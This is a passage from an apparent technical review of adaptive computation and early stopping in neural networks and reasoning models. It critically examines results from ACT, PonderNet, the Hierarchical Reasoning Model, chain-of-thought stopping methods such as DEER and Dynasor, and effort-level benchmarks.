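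Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared adaptive computation time (ACT) with a network that makes the same number of updates for every input. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy. The table shows the ACT setting that solved each task fastest and some of the fixed settings.

| Task | Method | Average updates per input | Training steps to solve |
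|---|---|---:|---:|
| Parity | ACT | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Fixed | 2.00 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Fixed | 3.00 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed | 5.00 | 514,000 |

Two updates per input were enough for parity and three for addition, even though the problems in both tasks varied in size. Fojo and colleagues conclude that fixed repeats need fewer updates than ACT. Their figures support this for addition, but on parity the ACT network used slightly fewer.

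The training speeds are weaker evidence, because Fojo and colleagues give only one figure per setting and the figures vary widely. ACT needed 53,000 steps on parity at one penalty and 356,000 at another. ACT's penalty and the fixed number of updates both need tuning, since two updates solved parity but not addition. However, all four fixed settings solved parity and three of them solved addition, so most of what ACT added on these tasks was the ability to update more than once. In another early comparison, *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) found that ACT had only marginal benefits over ordinary recurrent models.

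### PonderNet and longer problems

A fixed number of updates should do worse when test problems are much longer than the training problems, because the right number is no longer the one that worked in training. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, tested a revised form of learned halting in this situation. At each step $n$ their network outputs $\lambda_n$, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped yet. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is

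$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

If the first three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at those steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.24, and continues past the third with probability 0.16. Training computes the error of each step's output separately and weights it by $p_n$. At test time the network returns the output of the step where it stops, while ACT returns a blend of the outputs from its steps. PonderNet penalizes departures from a chosen distribution of stopping times instead of penalizing each step. This distribution is easier to set than a per-step penalty because its mean is a number of steps. When Banino and colleagues set that mean to ten, the network still learned to use about three steps.

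In the extrapolation test, PonderNet and ACT were trained on parity problems of 1 to 48 elements and tested on problems of 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet also used five steps on average, nearly twice as many as on problems of the sizes it was trained on. This is good evidence that learned halting can respond to difficulty outside its training range. But the test compared PonderNet only with ACT, so it doesn't show whether a network with a fixed five steps would have done as well.

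Banino and colleagues also report results on bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks. PonderNet and a Universal Transformer with ACT both solved all 20, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161. The paper that introduced bAbI called the tasks "prerequisite toy tasks", although Banino and colleagues describe them as real-world data in their abstract.

Later work on looped Transformers found that success on longer problems can depend on chance differences between training runs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They scored each model with an oracle that picks the best number of loops for each sum. All runs did well on short numbers, but some stayed accurate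 far beyond the training lengths while others became inaccurate soon after them. The standard deviation between runs was 8.7 percentage points for models trained with 20 loops and 12.2 for models trained with as many loops as digits. Ordinary Transformers varied by less than one point, but only because they all did badly on long numbers.

Randomly varying the number of loops during training, by up to five either way, made the runs more alike and raised their typical accuracy. Varying it by up to ten lowered accuracy again. A learned stopping rule gave the best oracle accuracy and the smallest spread on three of four tasks, though Kuo and colleagues warn that such a rule can also stabilise a computation that fails on long inputs. A halting rule used in training therefore affects what the network learns to compute. If a network trained with learned halting beats one trained without it, the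 advantage may be unrelated to how the network divides computation between questions at test time.

### What halting contributed to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers have examined the components of one such system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained this 27-million-parameter network from scratch on about 1,000 examples per task. They reported near-perfect accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest route through 30 × 30 mazes, where chain-of-thought models scored zero. HRM also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Solving an ARC puzzle means finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. People wrote these puzzles, but like generated tasks they have exact answers and need almost no outside knowledge.

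HRM has a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detailed work. In each round, it updates both modules a fixed number of times, produces a complete answer, and estimates the value of halting and of continuing. The halting value is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, and the continuing value is trained to match the higher of the two values after the next round. If the model estimates 0.6 for halting and 0.8 for continuing, it runs another round. Unlike Graves's loss, this reward includes no penalty for computation.

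ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the released model on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model scored 32%, which ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, called impressive for such a small model. The researchers then changed one part at a time.

| Change to HRM | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
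| Two rounds instead of one | +13 points |
| Eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 rounds | Better, by no more than a few points |
| Training with up to 16 rounds, then answering after one | More than 15 points above training with one round |
| Training only on the examples from the test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

Repeated refinement mattered a great deal, but mostly during training. A model trained with many rounds did much better even when it answered after only one, and further rounds at test time added less. HRM trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the test answers, and identifies each puzzle by a code that it must have seen in training. Removing the 560 other training tasks lowered the score by about ten points (last row), so most of the score came from fitting the test puzzles themselves.

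The row on halting does not concern test-time compute either, because ARC Prize followed HRM's released code and ran the maximum number of rounds on every test puzzle. ARC Prize lists the effect of halting at test time as an open question. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, changed the code so that the model followed its own halting rule on Sudoku. Accuracy was highest when every puzzle ran for the maximum number of rounds, and they concluded that halting does not improve performance at test time.

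That conclusion is narrow, because stopping early can raise accuracy only if later rounds turn correct answers into wrong ones, and its usual purpose is to save computation. The text of the paper reports no comparison between learned halting and a fixed number of rounds equal to its average. Ge and colleagues found that a well-trained HRM needs as few as two to four rounds on Sudoku. If most puzzles settle that quickly, a small fixed number of rounds would achieve much of the possible saving.

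Researchers disagree about whether two modules work better than one. Ge and colleagues replaced the two with a single module of the same total depth, which did as well or slightly better and trained in less than half the time. But in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026), a model with two internal states and learned halting solved 84.8% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 73.9% for a version with one state. Which design did better also depended on how training computed its updates. An ablation measures what a part adds in one setup, so the small contribution that ARC Prize found for halting may not hold in others.

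HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, has about 7 million parameters and reaches about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) traced much of that score to running the model on many transformed copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote, which uses a fixed amount of parallel test-time compute.

### Puzzles that outgrow the model

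Researchers usually cannot take a pretrained language model apart in this way, but they can make the questions harder and measure how accuracy and token use change.

In the grammar test, Petty and colleagues tested models from spring 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on 200 grammars and strings of up to 50 symbols. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to near-chance accuracy on the larger grammars. The reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens as the problems became harder, although a correct method would have needed many more. Where their reasoning was visible, the models shifted from working through the rules to guessing.

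*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had drawn wide attention to the same pattern in June 2025. It tested models on four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and used a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds failed completely on the largest puzzles, and reasoning models began to use fewer tokens as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed.

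Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, and the models had to write out all of them. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, far above the limit of 64,000. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) added that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people cannot take six or more pairs of travellers across without breaking the rules. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disc puzzle. But writing the program is a different test, since it is a textbook exercise and doesn't require the model to work through a long chain of steps.

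The output limit explains only part of the result. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at the same rate, and the models were already failing at that size. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), let models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but they still had difficulty at around eight discs. Once the researchers removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, models solved instances with more than 100 pairs. The original test had therefore understated what reasoning could do on River Crossing but had found a real limit on Tower of Hanoi.

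The fall in token use does not by itself show that the model is wrong to give up early. Giving up is a mistake only if more reasoning would have produced the answer. An experimenter can test this only by making the model reason for longer on the same questions.

### Ordering problems at several effort levels

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a test that allows this comparison. Each generated problem puts $n$ people in a line and describes each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob", with the sentences in shuffled order. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The generator then produces an equivalent version by turning some sentences around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffling the whole set.

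Guessing is a problem with yes-or-no questions, and asking a second version of each question helps detect it. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs.

Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the same questions at four effort levels. The table shows its accuracy on the original and rewritten versions.

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original | Rewritten | 2,048 people: original | Rewritten |
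|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

For lines of up to 1,024 people, moving from no effort to low effort added 20.6 points on the original version and used an average of 1,014 reasoning tokens. Moving from low to high effort used about as many tokens again but added only 2.2 points, since there was little left to gain. At 2,048 people, low effort was worse than none on both versions. Whether a little reasoning appears to help a lot or do harm therefore depends on which lengths a researcher tests. The longest set also presented the questions differently, so length may not fully explain the reversal.

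Results on the longest lines also show that stopping early can be a mistake. On the original version, GPT-5.4 used 3,623 tokens at low effort and was right 64.5% of the time. At high effort it used 15,130 tokens and was right 94% of the time, so it could solve most of these questions. On the rewritten version, which has the same answers, it used only 910 tokens at low effort, fewer than its average on the much shorter lines. But the extra tokens had almost no benefit there. At high effort it used 16,641 tokens and was right only 65% of the time, slightly less than with no reasoning.

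The gain of 20.6 points also does not measure skill at long chains of inference, because the task allows a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai point out. The person at the front of the line appears in only one sentence. If Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal and Cal is in front of Dan, a model can answer whether Amy is in front of Dan by finding the single sentence about Amy. Even for a line of 1,024 people, with 1,023 links, the question may need only one good search through a long prompt.

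The test also compares different amounts of reasoning without holding the average fixed, so it shows that reasoning helps on these problems but not whether GPT-5.4 divides its tokens well among them.

### When more reasoning does not help

For some generated tasks, extra reasoning barely helps. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count the repeated symbol in a list such as "a, a, a, a", lengthening the list until a model could no longer count reliably. Models were accurate up to some length, then answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as their standard counterparts, but could count only slightly further or even less far. Dai and Fan suggest that a model loses the tally while it reads the prompt and cannot rebuild it afterwards. If so, reasoning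 in text does not repair this weakness, and the result is weak evidence about tasks such as proofs, where a model can write down useful intermediate results.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one simple kind, a person has an apple and an orange, the question includes an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and the model has to say how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant number in their answer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but tended to apply the solution to a famous problem when a question only resembled it. In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, the most useful detail, and more on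 plausible but less informative ones such as sleep. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They prompted the model to reason more or less, and they compared its shorter and longer attempts at the same question when it reasoned freely. The comparison of free attempts cannot establish that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. The prompted comparison is better evidence of this. Because the tasks were chosen to expose such failures, the results show that a controller can gain accuracy by stopping early, but not how often it could do so on ordinary questions.

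## Stopping a chain of thought early

Reasoning models often keep writing long after they could have answered. In *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly interrupted DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a mathematics competition and asked for an answer each time. The model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens per problem, but it could typically give the correct answer after 830. A controller that stops the model early has to find that point without access to the correct answer.

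### Three signals on one question

Nguyen and colleagues group stopping methods by the evidence the controller uses: the model's hidden states, agreement among provisional answers, or other evidence that doesn't require a complete answer. One math problem can illustrate all three. The sequence 3, 15, 24, 48, … lists the multiples of 3 that are one less than a perfect square, and the problem is to find the remainder when its 1994th term is divided by 1,000. That term is $2992^2-1$, so the remainder is 63.

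*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain of thought into steps at paragraph breaks with a "wait" or "but", averages the model's hidden states over each step, and passes the average to a linear probe, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. The paper's most reliable probe predicts whether the model's answer at that point would match its answer after the full chain. The training labels come from comparing the model's own early and final answers, so training doesn't require correct answers.

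They ran this probe on the question above with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which produced a chain of 48 steps. The score was 0.07 at step 2 and 0.34 at step 37, then rose to 0.72 at step 38, where the model first reached 63. The score fell to 0.48 when the model began to check its work, then rose to 0.99 at step 41, where the model reached 63 again.

The stopping rule averages scores over ten steps, which guards against a chance spike but delays the stop. The published scores must be unaveraged, since a ten-step average could not jump from 0.48 to 0.99 in one step. Using the raw scores and a threshold of 0.7, the rule would stop the model at step 38. If the steps just before 37 scored about 0.34 and those after 41 stayed near 0.99, the average would not pass 0.7 until step 45, when stopping would save little.

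Wu and colleagues choose the threshold on 450 calibration questions. They start with the most cautious threshold and lower it while a statistical test indicates that the error rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of 10%, a threshold passes with at most about 36 errors, rather than 45, to allow for chance. The guarantee on the error rate holds only if new questions resemble the calibration questions. The order of the tests also relies on the expectation that longer reasoning does not make an error more likely.

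Dynasor, the system that Fu and colleagues built, uses provisional answers. Every 64 tokens or so, it appends a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and records what the model writes next. It then discards this text and lets the model continue. If $y_k$ is the latest provisional answer and $w$ is the number of recent answers to compare, the signal is

$$C_k=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_k].$$

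The model stops when $C_k$ reaches a threshold. With $w=3$ and a threshold of 1, answering 63 three times in a row would end the reasoning. Dynasor ignores answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". Agreement shows only that an answer has settled. If the model had miscounted by one and used $2993^2-1$, it could have given the wrong answer, 48, three times in a row, and Dynasor would still have stopped it.

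DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, checks the model's confidence when it is about to change direction. When the model writes "Wait", DEER replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer and calculates

$$\mathcal{C}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the highest probability that the model gives to any token at position $i$ of the answer. If $\mathcal{C}$ is above 0.95, the model stops. Otherwise it goes back and continues reasoning. In the example, the model writes "Wait" in step 39, just after it first reaches 63. Suppose it writes the answer as two tokens, "6" and "3". Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 give a confidence of 0.98, so it stops. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 give 0.89, so it goes on.

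DEER writes a short trial answer, but Nguyen and colleagues class it as answer-free because it uses probabilities and doesn't compare complete answers. Other answer-free methods don't use trial answers. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a rule that stops once the average entropy falls below a threshold, and DTSR prompts the model to assess whether it has reasoned enough. All of these methods depend on the model judging its own progress accurately. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which introduced DTSR, cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and increasingly so as they reason for longer.

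### What the developers found

All three methods shortened reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy in their developers' own tests. Wu and colleagues cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on questions from the same collection as their training data, though they tested only 50 questions. The reduction was at most 20% on other benchmarks, and on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, their probe did no better than cutting every chain at a fixed length. Fu and colleagues used 11–29% fewer tokens at equal accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

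Yang and colleagues reported that, across 11 models, DEER shortened chains of thought by an average of 19% to 80% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5 points. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from runs that would otherwise have ended without an answer. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% on GPQA Diamond with DEER and 23.7% without it, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper describes a run in which the model checked its work endlessly and never answered, and it reports larger accuracy gains under tighter token limits. Some of the gain may therefore disappear when a model has enough tokens to finish.

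### A shared test of ten methods

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods on the same chains of thought, using five open models: Gemma 4 E4B, gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and R1-Qwen3-8B. Five of their eight benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, including GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. LiveCodeBench covers programming, and TruthfulQA and HaluEval test whether a model avoids false statements.

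For each question, a model wrote one full chain of thought of up to 32,000 tokens, which the researchers then replayed to every stopping method. They ran AIME and GPQA Diamond three times and the other benchmarks once. Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, which read hidden states, needed retraining for these models, and the researchers used only mathematics problems to do it. The other methods kept their default settings, apart from changes for code.

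To compare the methods, Nguyen and colleagues created a score called Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE). It combines accuracy and token use, and measures both against an oracle that picks the smallest budget that gave a correct answer to each question. Let $\bar a_0$ be the model's accuracy without reasoning, $\bar a_H$ the oracle's accuracy and $\bar a_m$ the method's accuracy. The method's share of the available gain, $G_m$, is the fraction of 1,000 evenly spaced accuracy targets between $\bar a_0$ and $\bar a_H$ that it reaches. When $\bar a_m$ lies between the two, this is almost exactly

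$$G_m=\frac{\bar a_m-\bar a_0}{\bar a_H-\bar a_0}.$$

The score multiplies this by a ratio of token costs:

$$\mathrm{TITE}_m=G_m\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\bar C_H}{\bar C_m}\right),$$

where $\bar C_H$ and $\bar C_m$ are the average numbers of tokens that the oracle and the method use, including checks.

A method can keep all of a model's accuracy and still have a low TITE if it rarely stops early. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b solved 38.5% of problems without reasoning and 51.0% with full reasoning, while the oracle solved 62.4%. Statistical Early Exit, which stops according to the model's uncertainty, solved 51.4%, or 54% of the available gain. Its TITE was 0.038, which implies about 14 times as many tokens as the oracle. DTSR-1, a variant of DTSR, solved 46.4%, or 33% of the gain, but its TITE was higher, at 0.141, because it used about 2.3 times the oracle's tokens.

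Halving the tokens raises TITE as much as doubling the share of the gain, so a user who needs correct programs might still prefer Statistical Early Exit to DTSR-1. The scores also depend on the oracle, but Nguyen and colleagues don't list its budgets or say how many tokens it uses on questions it never solves. They also ran fixed budgets but left them out of their tables of accuracy and TITE, so the tables can't show whether any method beats a plain token limit with the same average token use.

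### Results by domain and model

The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, with TITE in brackets. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) introduced PUMA, which looks for repetitive reasoning before it checks a provisional answer.

| Method | Mathematics and science | Code | Factuality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Oracle | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
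| Thought Calibration (hidden states) | 66.1% (0.216) | 45.8% (0.104) | 60.2% (0.119) |
| TERMINATOR (hidden states) | 45.0% (0.089) | 41.0% (0.051) | 54.9% (0.036) |
| Dynasor (provisional answers) | 70.9% (0.286) | not tested | 61.0% (0.068) |
| PUMA (provisional answers) | 79.9% (0.278) | not tested | 60.5% (0.110) |
| DEER (answer-free) | 77.3% (0.381) | 52.8% (0.074) | 59.4% (0.095) |
| EntroCut (answer-free) | 77.3% (0.380) | 47.8% (0.098) | 59.5% (0.096) |
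| DTSR-1 (answer-free) | 70.4% (0.281) | 46.4% (0.141) | 60.0% (0.086) |
| Statistical Early Exit (answer-free) | 82.4% (0.191) | 51.4% (0.038) | 60.9% (0.060) |

Statistical Early Exit did not differ significantly from full reasoning, so its TITE is roughly what a model would score if it never stopped early. On mathematics and science, DEER and EntroCut scored twice as high as Statistical Early Exit with gpt-oss-20b but lost about 5 points of accuracy. With Gemma, they scored no better than it did. With Qwen3.5-9B, EntroCut scored slightly higher (0.207 against 0.176) and lost 8 points of accuracy.

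The same settings worked much better for some models than for others. DEER's accuracy loss on mathematics and science ranged from 1.7 points with Gemma to 11.6 with Qwen3.5-4B. Dynasor lost 2.7 points with Gemma and 28.3 with Qwen3.5-4B. PUMA lost less than 4 points with four of the models but 15 with Qwen3.5-4B. A rule that stopped when enough of the methods agreed had the highest TITE on that model, 0.299, but still lost more than 10 points.

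The probes that read hidden states performed inconsistently. On mathematics and science, the subject closest to its training data, Thought Calibration scored 30.8% with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 46.9% for the same model without reasoning. But it had the highest TITE on code with Gemma, 0.468, although its training data contained no code. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it to recognise valid stopping points, whereas Wu and colleagues' best probe predicts whether the answer will stay the same, so the poor results may reflect the retraining as much as the method. With R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR did worse than no reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) had already reported that the method works best on questions like those in its training data and that its signal shows no sharp change on very hard problems.

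Code was difficult for nearly every method. No method had a TITE above 0.15 with any model except Gemma. With Qwen3.5-9B, full reasoning solved 53.0% of the problems, DEER solved 44.5%, and DTSR-1 solved 34.2%, slightly less than the model solved without reasoning. Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss from DEER on code with older models.

This test leaves out methods that compare complete answers because provisional programs take too many tokens. A shorter probe reveals little, because the first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function declaration, which look much the same whether or not the model has solved the problem. The researchers therefore allowed DEER and similar methods five times as many probe tokens on code and slightly lowered their thresholds. Yang and colleagues appear to count only the length of the final response, which would exclude the trial programs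 that DEER discarded.

On the factuality benchmarks, full reasoning added only 3 to 8 points, so a good stopping rule had little to preserve. With Qwen3.5-4B, DEER scored 46.5%, below the model's 52.4% without reasoning. The oracle scored 68.3%, which Nguyen and colleagues take as evidence of substantial room for improvement. Much of that apparent room may be luck, especially on HaluEval, where every question has only two answers.

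### Costs that replay leaves out

Replaying a single chain per question does not show how much the results would vary between chains. The test also left out waiting time and the work of handling the cache, so it understates the overhead of frequent checks. With a check every 64 tokens, Dynasor interrupts a chain of 6,400 tokens about 100 times. If each check used the full 20 tokens that Nguyen and colleagues allowed on non-code tasks, the checks would add 31% to the chain, and Dynasor would have to cut about a quarter of the total length to use no more tokens than a chain without checks. An answer such as 63 needs only a few tokens, so the overhead is usually smaller, but every interruption still takes time on a real server.

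Yang and colleagues measured waiting time and found that DEER reduced it by 28–40% on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 36–59% when the model wrote trial answers in parallel with its reasoning. Fu and colleagues found that a server running Dynasor could handle up to 3.3 times as many requests within the same deadlines, though some of that gain came from scheduling related requests together. Neither result shows how fast the other methods would run, or how much time DEER would save on code.

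Nguyen and colleagues also found that some models kept reasoning in their final answers after a forced stop, and that some correct answers had weaker reasoning behind them.

### Correct answers lost along the way

A model that has reached the correct answer may later switch to a wrong one. To measure how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues took each correct answer from one stopping method and checked the answers from methods that stopped later in the same chain. If one of four later answers was wrong, the error rate for that starting answer was 25%. With gpt-oss-20b, the average rate was 0.8% on AIME, 3.6% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. With R1-Qwen3-8B, it reached 20.6% on HaluEval.

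These rates overstate how often reasoning does harm, because some of the early answers were correct by chance. If a model guessed at random each time on yes-or-no questions, half of its correct early answers would be followed by wrong ones, even though reasoning had done no harm.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test to separate real losses from chance. They picked random stopping points along each chain and had the model write eight answers from each point. The test used 30 AIME questions and 128–196 questions from each of four other benchmarks. For every chain, they fitted the closest pattern in which the probability of a correct answer never falls as reasoning continues. They simulated answers from this pattern to see how large a fall would appear by chance alone.

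Suppose a model gives 4 correct answers out of 8 at one point, 7 out of 8 at the next, and 5 out of 8 at the last. Accuracy falls by 25 percentage points between the last two points. The other two pairs of points show no fall, so the average across all three pairs is 8.3 points. The closest pattern without a fall has success rates of 50%, 75% and 75%. Simulating eight answers at each point with those rates would still produce an average fall of about 4 points, so the observed fall exceeds the simulated one by about 4 points.

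In the real data, the excess averaged 1.17 points and was largest for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, at 3.55 points. Every combination of model and benchmark in the test departed from the steady pattern by more than chance would predict. On average, accuracy still rose with longer reasoning. Some of the falls may come from interrupting the model at an awkward moment, such as halfway through testing a wrong alternative, rather than from the model permanently abandoning the correct answer.

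The losses are therefore small on average, but they matter for methods that assume accuracy never falls as the budget grows. One such method, TALE, searches for the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the range. If a budget of 4,000 tokens fails, TALE rules out all smaller budgets, including one of 2,000 that might have worked.

Stopping too soon was a more common problem, and caused most of the failures of Dynasor, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, among others. But some wrong answers given at an early stop would have been wrong anyway. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* calls a stop premature only if the full chain reaches the correct answer. If the full chain is also wrong, stopping early saves tokens without losing a correct answer. Some controllers try to recognise these cases. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) lets a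 controller either commit to an answer or hand the question to a fallback when the question looks unsolvable.

### A peak at 12,000 tokens

If long reasoning often did harm, a model's overall accuracy should eventually fall as its token budget grows. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report such a fall in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, another open reasoning model, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit and adding the word "Wait" if it would have stopped sooner.

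| Budget (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Each of the 60 problems counts for 1.67 percentage points. The fall after 12,000 tokens is about half a problem for DeepSeek-R1-32B and about one problem for s1-32B, while the rise between 500 and 8,000 tokens is 13 to 15 problems. The results therefore support a steep rise that levels off, but not a decline.

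Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points for the change in DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy, which is far too narrow for 60 problems. If two answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the interval would run from about −7 to +4 points. The accuracy figures are also puzzling. A score of 55.8% would mean 33.5 correct answers out of 60, but the setup they describe gives one fixed answer per problem and budget.

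Zhou and colleagues' counts of changed answers have the same problem. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 111 correct answers on only 60 problems. From 12,000 tokens onwards, they count 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, a net loss of 55, yet accuracy fell by less than one point. These counts cannot be right unless they include repeated runs that Zhou and colleagues do not describe.

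DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when the model wrote long chains without being forced to continue. But this compares accuracy on different questions, and models tend to write more on harder ones.

Even a real fall in accuracy at 16,000 tokens would be weak evidence about stopping early. Some of those chains are long only because the researchers added "Wait" where the model would have stopped. A controller that can only shorten chains never extends one past the model's own stopping point, so it could not gain anything by avoiding the harm from forced continuation.

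## Effort settings, token limits and shared budgets

Users of commercial models choose an effort level or set a token limit, and the trained model determines when to stop. Testing these settings shows how much accuracy the extra computation adds, but not whether the model uses it on the questions where it helps most.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes how developers build effort levels. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its prompt. Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem, while DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate specialists with different length penalties and distilled them into one model. Inkling, another open-weight model, learned to respond to a numerical effort value paired with a per-token penalty. These methods influence how much a model writes, but none ensures that a model will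 solve at a higher setting every problem it solves at a lower one.

### Where higher effort helps

Two benchmarks that cover the newest models show large gains from higher effort. Both test agents, models that work in many steps, running commands and reading the results before deciding what to do next. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York and gives agents 210 tasks that use the company's records, such as forecasting courier pay and banning fraudulent accounts. A program scores most tasks from 0 to 100, often by what the agent's decision would have earned or cost the company. The table shows the mean scores of some of the 14 models.

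| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

One task shows what extra effort can achieve. The agent has to work out which discount offers paid off among members and non-members. In most failing runs, the model inferred membership from the contract dates. But a customer whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, while the contract stays open for weeks. GPT-6.1 Sol made the same mistake at first, then checked its rule against a day's orders, found 1,057 that contradicted it, and started again. Only three of the 47 combinations of model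 and effort level produced the correct table: GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Astra, each at extra-high effort. All three models failed at every lower level.

Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so the small drops after medium effort are probably noise. Context windows and the 500-step limit may have held some models back. All 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, and 43 of the 56 that reached the step limit came from Muse Spark 1.3.

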